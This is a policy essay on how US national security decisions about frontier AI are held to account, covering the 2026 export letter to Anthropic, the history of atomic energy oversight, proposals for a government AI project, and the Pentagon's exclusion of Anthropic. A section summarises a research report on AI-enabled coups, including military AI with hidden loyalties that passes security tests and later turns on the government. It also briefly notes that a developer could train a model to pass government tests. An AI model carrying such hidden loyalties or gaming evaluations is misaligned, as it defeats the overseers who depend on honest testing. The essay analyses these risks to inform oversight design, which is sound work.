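# Accountability for national security decisions about advanced AI development

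## Who makes security decisions about AI, and what accountability means

Governments now decide many questions about advanced AI on national security grounds. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

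The letter is an example of a security-driven decision, which is a government decision about building, releasing, selling or using AI that officials justify on national security grounds. Other examples include a defence ministry dropping a supplier, or a committee stopping a foreign buyer from taking over an AI company. Most of these decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In nearly all of them, some of the evidence is secret, so the people affected and the public can't easily judge whether the officials were right.

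### The powers in use

American officials mostly rely on powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, ranked about a dozen of them by how useful they were likely to be for overseeing AI. Export rules, the Defense Production Act and conditions on federal funding came near the top, while investment review and the Atomic Energy Act came lower. The main means of influence, with the people who hold them in the United States, are these:

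- Buying and refusing to buy. Each agency chooses its own suppliers. For military systems the buyer is the Department of War, the name that the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has used since September 2025. An agency can also make a finding of "supply chain risk", which lets it exclude a technology supplier on security grounds.
- Export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which technology needs a licence to leave the country. It can publish a rule, or it can send an "is-informed letter", a private letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export.
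- Testing before release. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) designs the arrangements. As De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes them, developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models.
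- Investment review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies under the Treasury's chairmanship, examines foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block them.
- Classification. The president, and the officials he authorises, decide what is secret.
- Compulsory production powers. The president holds these under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of very large models report on their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

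It is unclear whether any of these lets the president require every developer to submit its models for approval. A Lawfare review of possible powers shortlisted three statutes and quickly dismissed two, leaving the Defense Production Act. The June order invokes no statute, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would soon stop a compulsory permit system with no statutory basis.

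Much of the government's influence therefore runs through requests and agreements. Later in June, the AI company OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few "trusted partners", organisations that receive a restricted model before the public does, and said publicly that the government had asked it to. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that President Trump announced a task force on AI in October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). Such arrangements can change what a company does without any official using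 a legal power that a court could examine.

### What accountability means

People use "accountability" loosely, often to mean good government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition is narrow enough to check against facts. A decision-maker, which may be one official or a whole agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a review body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The review body can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences.

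Transparency alone does not count as accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition. A statement that an official is free to give or withhold does not count either. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include penalties. Bovens requires only that penalties be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely passing on information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so as not to exclude bodies that cannot punish anyone, such as an auditor that exposes waste and leaves parliament to press the minister.

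He also describes what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many officials handle a policy that an outsider cannot tell who is answerable for it. This problem is common in AI policy. For example, Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes how the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for records about the government's arrangements for reviewing models before release.

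Security decisions can be reviewed before or after they take effect, and the timing matters. Bovens considers accountability retrospective by nature and places advance approval under the wider idea of control. He admits that the line is thin, because a parliamentary committee can make ministers justify their position before they leave for a negotiation. With AI, timing can decide the outcome, since a company may lose a product or a contract long before a judge hears the case.

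The other distinction is between public and closed review. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to review government applications to watch individuals before the surveillance begins. Closed review can still meet Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a body able to question and judge but does not require an audience. But outsiders can't check the quality of a closed review unless some of it later becomes public. Congress has required officials to consider declassifying the court's important opinions, and Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, writes that the released versions have made the public much better able to judge whether some surveillance was legal.

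### The ordinary checks, and what security does to them

The checks operate at close to full strength when an agency issues an ordinary federal regulation. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. A company that objects can sue, and the judge asks whether the agency has drawn a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A congressional committee can summon the agency's head, an inspector general can open an investigation, and any member of the public can ask for the records.

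Congress removed much of the usual accountability for export controls from the start. A section of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the usual law on rulemaking and judicial review. The same section requires the president to notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the export regulations, and to explain the proposed amendments. An "is-informed" letter to a single company does not amend a regulation, so on a plain reading the president does not have to notify the committees about it.

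Companies need published standards to know in advance what will get them into trouble, and judges need them to evaluate decisions. The worst case is secret law. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* opens with a memorandum in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda and the Taliban. The public learned of the memorandum from a newspaper in June 2004.

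Secrecy interferes less with written reasons than with published standards. The law professor Ashley Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), found that US officials often write down reasons for classified decisions even when no court or committee is likely to read them. They write for the colleagues who must carry out the decision, for later administrations and for foreign allies. Deeks argues that writing reasons down improves decisions and restrains the people who make them. She claims only that secret reasons are better than none, and thinks public reasons are almost always better still. An inspector general or a later government can read a secret memorandum, though a company affected by the decision cannot see it and respond.

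Congress can bar courts by statute from reviewing security decisions. ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under the export law in force in 1991 as "final and unreviewable", and the present exemption from review is much the same. A company can still argue that a decision breaches the Constitution or falls outside the statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) makes the second argument about the June letter, questioning whether typing a prompt into a model counts as exporting anything.

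When a case does reach a judge, the government benefits from judicial deference, the courts' practice of accepting the executive's judgement on security matters unless it is plainly unsupported. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a review board could not second-guess the Navy's denial of a security clearance, because predicting who might compromise secrets was a job for officials with the relevant expertise. Deference is weaker than a bar on review, since the government must still defend its decision in court and can lose.

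Congressional committees have the widest powers on paper, including the power to change the law. On secret matters, they hear witnesses behind closed doors and read the classified annex, the secret part of a report whose main text is public. A member who finds something alarming there cannot tell voters what it was. Deeks argues in a later book, *The Double Black Box*, that AI makes this worse because it adds systems that are hard to explain to programmes that are already secret. As Patel notes in a review of the book, Congress may then not know which incidents to investigate. It may also not be keen to find out, since both parties agree that AI is the key to competing with China. The book is about agencies' own use of AI, so its argument applies only partly to decisions about the companies that build it.

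An inspector general investigates an agency from inside and reports to its head and to Congress. Access to the agency's files gives inspectors general a large advantage over most outsiders, but they can only make recommendations, and they depend on staff and money. Patel wrote in July 2025 that the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight personnel. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that run at machine speed. In it, OpenAI promises oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. Those bodies would keep control of their evidence and findings, but they would be using the products of a company that supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified systems, and they may one day have to examine that company's products.

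When the official channels fail, the remaining means of accountability is public disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, though agencies may withhold classified ones. The press sometimes discloses documents sooner, as when Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it.

### The argument over secrecy and discretion

The best argument for letting officials act fast and in private rests on the nature of the danger. If a released model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, it can do so immediately, while a public consultation takes months. Some facts also lose their value or do harm once they are public. Publishing the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards gives it to everyone who wants it. A developer who knows the government's tests in detail can train a model to pass them, and a report on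 how a foreign group is using a model may reveal how an intelligence agency found out. Deeks accepts that officials cannot publicise the reasons for many legitimate security actions without defeating their purpose. The evidence is also technical and partly classified, and a judge who sees a fraction of it for a few weeks may well do worse than the specialists. This gap in expertise is also the main argument for judicial deference.

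Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) condemns the administration's conduct at length, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

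The first argument against secrecy is that it shuts out the people most likely to notice a mistake. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described the flaw behind the June letter as enough to make a cyber weapon work. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and said the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". British and American officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Somebody was badly wrong, but outsiders could not work out who because the government did not publish its evidence.

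Favouritism is harder to document. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. Under unpublished rules, no outsider could rule this out. Retaliation is a more immediate worry, because the June letter went to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated it. This does not prove a vindictive motive, but without a stated standard, an official who was genuinely alarmed would have sent much the same letter as one who was retaliating.

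The arguments for discretion justify less than their defenders sometimes claim. Urgency is a reason to act before review, but not to skip review a month later. A closed hearing is enough to protect test methods. Neither concern justifies keeping the legal basis of a decision, or the general standard behind it, secret. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an emergency power along these lines, with written determinations, strict time limits and judicial review. It also points out that expertise has to exist before anyone can defer to it, so Congress would have to create a credible evaluator as well as the power to act on its findings.

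### Secrets that people know about, and secrets that they do not

Secrets differ in how much they obstruct accountability. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. In his example, photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside has any idea they exist. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

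Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify, because people who do not suspect that a secret exists cannot ask for it, sue for it or vote against those who hide it. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is difficult to request records that one does not know exist. Pozen favours a limited remedy in which officials admit that a secret exists, or tell a few more people inside government, which they can often do without revealing its contents.

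By this measure, the American framework for reviewing models before release is a shallow secret. The White House announced that it had completed the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The announcement was enough for Protect Democracy to sue and for several senators to write to ask for details. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Is-informed letters can be deeper secrets. The government does not make them public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, so an outsider may hear of one only if the company that receives it discloses it.

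Shallow secrets can still be harmful. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to those that conceal illegal conduct, where the public knows that the government is withholding something but cannot establish that it broke the law.

### Five questions

Bovens's definition, together with the problem of legal power, yields five questions to put to any security-driven decision.

1. Who decided? The signature on a letter may belong to one department and the choice to another, or to the White House.
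2. Under what power? The answer may be a statute, an executive order, a contract or nothing more than a request.
3. With what stated reasons? It matters whether officials gave them in public, in a classified document or not at all, and whether they gave them at the time or only once someone had sued.
4. Who could review it? A review body counts only if it could get at the evidence and question the people responsible, and it matters whether it could do so before the decision took effect.
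5. What followed? A court may have struck the decision down or the officials may have withdrawn it, or it may have stood with no consequence for anyone except the company concerned.

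## The oversight of atomic energy after 1946, and proposals for a government AI project

In 1946, Congress created a permanent system to oversee atomic energy, a secret and dangerous technology. It took most of that system apart between 1974 and 1977. People who want a government AI project tend to cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb, but very few people outside that programme could question it. Congress's decision after the war about who would supervise the bomb-makers is the part of this history that bears on accountability.

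### The commission and the bodies around it

In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill, drafted by the War Department, to create a powerful commission closely tied to the military. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study, several senators feared that merely referring the bill to the Military Affairs Committee would signal that atomic energy was only for war. The Senate formed a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, whose own bill became law in August 1946.

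The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. The president had to decide at least once a year how much of this material the commission would produce.

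Three other bodies watched the commission:

- The Military Liaison Committee consisted of representatives of the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to keep them informed about anything with a military use. If they objected to a decision, they could take it to the head of either department, who could take it to the president for a final ruling.
- The General Advisory Committee had nine civilian members, whom the president appointed to advise on scientific and technical questions. It met at least four times a year. Its first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory.
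- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives. It alone handled "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" on atomic energy, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of everything it did.

The military could appeal the commission's decisions to higher officials, while the scientists could only advise. Congress gave itself the strongest position, through a joint committee that could write legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. The requirement to keep the committee "currently" informed also entitled its members to hear of a decision while they could still change it.

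The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the commission and its two advisory committees, and extended the duty to inform the joint committee to the Department of Defense. It also required some decisions, such as agreements to share nuclear technology with foreign governments, to be submitted to the joint committee thirty days before they took effect. Outsiders rarely get to review decisions about AI in advance today. The act also let private companies own and run reactors under licence, which later caused the system a great deal of trouble.

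### Secret from the moment it exists

The 1946 act created a category called "restricted data", which the 1954 act defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material for them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The government interprets the rule as covering even a weapon design that a private citizen works out at home from library books.

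Restricted data also divided Congress, because the joint committee was the only committee that could see it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the joint committee "jealously guarded" what it knew. A senator outside the committee who doubted its advice on a weapons programme had little information with which to assess it. In effect, the committee's eighteen members held the executive to account on behalf of more than five hundred colleagues, who mostly had to trust them.

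Only one court has tested whether the government can use the rule to stop a publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by the activist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design without access to classified documents. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, asked a federal court to block the article.

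In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren saw two differences. The Pentagon Papers concerned past events while the article described a weapon, and this time a statute expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. He also reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be worse than the harm to press freedom from a mistaken ruling against it.

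The government filed part of its evidence in secret, so the magazine's lawyers could not discuss it with their clients. That spring a researcher found official reports containing much of the same information on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had released them by mistake, and Warren left the injunction in place. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur with similar details. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. No higher court decided whether the rule on restricted data is constitutional.

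*United States v. Progressive* shows that a court can examine a security claim before the government gets the restriction it wants, and that it matters whether a statute supports the government's position. The case is less encouraging about how judges weigh evidence. Warren relied mostly on the size of the possible disaster, and that reasoning would favour the government in almost any dispute over a sufficiently dangerous technology. The injunction lasted about six months and ended because the information became public anyway.

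### What the joint committee changed

Scholars have called the joint committee the most powerful congressional committee in American history. The Congressional Research Service quotes the political scientist H. L. Nieburg, who wrote that people credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, the rescue of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from hostile admirals, and almost everything in the civilian power programme.

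The hydrogen bomb is the most important of these and the hardest to assess. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme to build it, and most of the commissioners agreed. McMahon, by then the joint committee's chairman, pressed President Truman to go ahead, which he did in January 1950. But military leaders and others around the president also wanted the bomb, so the joint committee was probably one of several influences on his decision. The public had no part in the argument until November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the joint committee, let slip on television that scientists were working on a far larger bomb. In Pozen's terms, this turned a deep secret into a shallow one.

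The committee also did more ordinary accountability work. In 1949 it investigated a senator's charge of "incredible mismanagement" against the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, and its majority cleared him. In 1957 it held public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which put on the record much evidence that the commission had not been eager to discuss.

In all three achievements on Nieburg's list, the committee pushed the executive to do more with atomic energy. This doesn't mean the committee failed as a review body, since a legislature may reasonably want more of something than the executive does. But the cases are poor evidence that a committee of this kind would slow or stop a programme its members favoured.

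The statute explains only part of the committee's power. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress did not set out to create so strong a committee, and that personalities and circumstances made it one. A new committee with the same legal wording could turn out much weaker.

### How the overseer became a promoter

The 1954 act gave the commission the conflicting duties of encouraging a private nuclear power industry and regulating its safety through licensing. The joint committee also wanted the industry to succeed. A 1957 law named after two of the committee's members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, capped what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident, because companies and insurers were unwilling to go ahead without a cap.

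Some of the closeness came from who sat on the committee. Members could stay as long as they liked, and many came from places with a stake in the work. A print that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy issued in the early 1970s lists members from New Mexico (home to Los Alamos), Tennessee (Oak Ridge), Washington (the Hanford plutonium works) and Idaho (the national reactor testing station). These members understood the subject unusually well, and they also had constituents whose jobs depended on the work.

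During the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that the commission's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. Alvin Weinberg, the director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a long-serving chairman of the joint committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. The firmest check in those years came from outside the system, when a federal appeals court held in 1971 that the commission's reading of a new environmental law made a "mockery" of it and ordered the commission to rewrite its licensing rules. The judges had no special access to secrets, but they had no stake in the industry and were applying a public law.

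Some abuses stayed hidden for as long as the joint committee existed. In April 1947 a commission official instructed staff to keep secret any document on experiments with human subjects that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The memorandum became public only in the 1990s, almost two decades after the committee was abolished. A right to be "fully and currently informed" works only if officials are willing to share information or members know what to ask.

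Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons. The joint committee had lost the agency it was created to oversee, and other committees wanted its jurisdiction. In 1977 the House took away its legislative powers, and Congress then abolished it. The US Code's provisions on the *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* transferred its files to the ordinary committees and require the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep those committees informed instead.

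The idea of a joint committee has come back more than once since then. In 2004, for example, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested one for intelligence, modelled on the one for atomic energy. The Senate reorganised its own committees that October but did not adopt the suggestion.

### Proposals for a government AI project

Some bills now before Congress borrow from nuclear oversight, but the best-known proposals for a government AI project came from outside Congress. They contain much more detail about who would run the project than about who would oversee it.

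Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a government AI project in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Researchers at the leading companies would move to secure sites. The companies might keep their legal identity and work for the government much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon. A military-style chain of command would lead up to the president.

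Aschenbrenner argues for a government AI project mainly on the grounds that private companies cannot keep their models safe from Chinese spies and that no society should leave a decisive weapon to an unelected chief executive. He relies on existing institutions to check the project, such as the Constitution, the courts and the civilian chain of command, which have contained a government with overwhelming force for two centuries. They do look strong compared with a company board. But Congress had the same institutions in 1946 and thought that atomic energy also needed a dedicated committee with a statutory right to information. Aschenbrenner does not design an equivalent for AI.

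The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) turned a similar idea into a recommendation. The commission, a twelve-member body that Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China, voted unanimously for the report. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The executive branch would control the money through broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the system that lets defence orders go ahead of others.

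The recommendation names no body to oversee the programme to build human-level AI, and it includes no duty to inform Congress about it. Elsewhere on the same list, the commission did ask Congress to make BIS report certain export licences, including those for blacklisted Chinese companies, to the relevant committees within 30 days of granting them. Congress could have added its own conditions to the AI programme's funding, but multiyear contracts would have made it harder to use the annual budget for that purpose later.

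The opposite worry, that the people in charge of such a project might turn it against everyone else, is the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research group, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report. They argue that AI more capable than people would make it possible for a handful of people, or even one, to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which it could help:

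- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Coups have always needed many willing people, and this one would not.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later turn on the government.
- A few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

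Davidson and colleagues take no side between public and private control, because the danger could come from either a company or a government. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Under this plan, overseers would have AI systems of their own, so they would not depend entirely on what a project tells them about itself.

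The atomic system would have met only some of these demands. It had a well-informed overseer, but it gave one agency control of nearly everything and barred other committees from the evidence. Aschenbrenner's project would concentrate capability in a similar way. He and Forethought disagree mainly about whether the existing institutions would still work if one organisation held systems that nobody outside it could match. His two centuries of evidence come from a time when presidents needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. Forethought argues that this protection may disappear.

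The argument over ownership has since intensified. In June 2026 R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* dismissed the case for state control as one made about every powerful new technology. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to "oligarchs". Neither public nor private ownership determines who could question the people in charge.

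### The Genesis Mission

The US government has not set up the programme that the China commission recommended, though it has used similar language. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on November 24, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission's purpose is narrower. It uses AI to speed up scientific research by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. It trains scientific models and builds AI agents, but it does not take over the companies that make frontier models or try to outbuild them.

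The energy secretary runs the mission, and the president's science adviser gives it general direction. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it from day to day. The secretary must report on the mission to the president each year, through the science adviser and the White House budget office. The report has to cover the computing platform, its users, research results, partnerships with companies and any further powers the mission needs. The order does not require the secretary to report on misuse or security failures, or to send anything to Congress. It also contains the usual clause saying that nobody can enforce it in court.

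Other checks still apply. The energy secretary, who runs Genesis, must keep the ordinary committees informed, a duty that survived from the atomic system. A committee could argue that this duty covers Genesis too, although Congress wrote it with atomic energy in mind. The department also has an inspector general.

So far the budget has been the most effective check. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reported that both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December Congress had still not passed the budget, and the department was running on last year's funding until December 11. Gil called Congress "an indispensable partner" and said he had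 been briefing its committees for months. He has a strong reason to explain himself, though the order does not require him to. He has also had to answer reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission, which he disputed, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the mission's results at its first anniversary, including 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. The list is useful, but the department chose what to put on it. By Bovens's definition, it is transparency rather than accountability, because no one in particular had to examine it.

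### Where the comparison fails

The government owned the atomic material and plants and held the secrets, so a committee that could see everything the commission did could see almost all atomic energy work. Frontier AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, which also employ most of the people who know how to build them. Even Genesis depends on computing and model access that companies contribute. A joint committee with full access to every federal agency would still miss most of what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic, unless Congress also gave it rights over the companies.

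The decision to release a model has no nuclear counterpart either. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She thinks the analogy is useful to the extent that both hold enormous individual responsibility. But a company head decides whether to sell the public a general-purpose tool that a few buyers might later misuse, for example to build a weapon, and no president has had to make that kind of decision.

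Officials could not easily apply the physical controls to AI either. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy in hours. A "restricted data" rule for AI would have to cover methods that researchers around the world have already published, and the government would probably face the argument over free speech that it avoided in 1979. Public sale does help accountability in one way, because outside researchers can test a released model and contradict the official account of it, which no outsider could do with a hydrogen bomb.

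The civilian reactor industry after 1954 resembles AI development more closely than the bomb program does. Private companies built the reactors and sold power to the public, while a federal agency both regulated their safety and promoted the industry. Congress took twenty years to separate those two jobs. The Commerce Department now does both for AI, since it tests frontier models and controls their export while promoting American technology companies abroad.

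## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court cases that followed

The government owned nearly everything in the atomic energy programme, so its officials seldom had to bargain with suppliers. The Pentagon, however, buys its AI from private companies, which can refuse its terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Within a week, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War had formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. A judge in California struck down the label in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version of it in September.

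### The argument over contract terms

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the ruling that decided the California case, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, apparently with few complaints. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

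Claude Gov, the government's version of the model, had looser terms of use than the commercial version. By January 2026, its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Both prohibitions were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military was using the model.

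In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other AI companies. In a section of a memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

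Both sides had a serious argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to stay within the law gives Americans little protection. Hegseth held that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, made the same point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier who can withhold or alter a vital technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

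Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

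These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude endangers military systems and the other that it is essential to the military. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 but again offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### From a social media post to a formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and "woke". Hegseth then accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk, barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and said the decision was final.

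The officials wrote down their reasons afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei since December, wrote a four-page memorandum. It said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. Michael complained that the company had insisted on restrictions beyond those in the law, had sought a role in approving operations, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

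Two of these charges looked weaker once Michael had to explain them in court. By "approval role" he meant a remark at a December meeting that the Pentagon could telephone Anthropic to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. The charge that Anthropic had questioned an operation was based on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

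Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic learned of it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's offices to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days.

### Two statutes

Hegseth used two separate laws, and this later allowed the courts to reach different results. Their main provisions are:

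| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on buying technology for sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across government |
| Supply chain risk | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it | The risk that "any person" may sabotage the technology, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
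| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, and the agency head must also specify which kinds of purchasing action the finding allows |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require notice in advance | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond before the finding, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action; the agency must then give both as soon as practicable |
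| Court review | The statute limits review, but a supplier can still sue in a district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review the action, and the supplier has 60 days to petition it |

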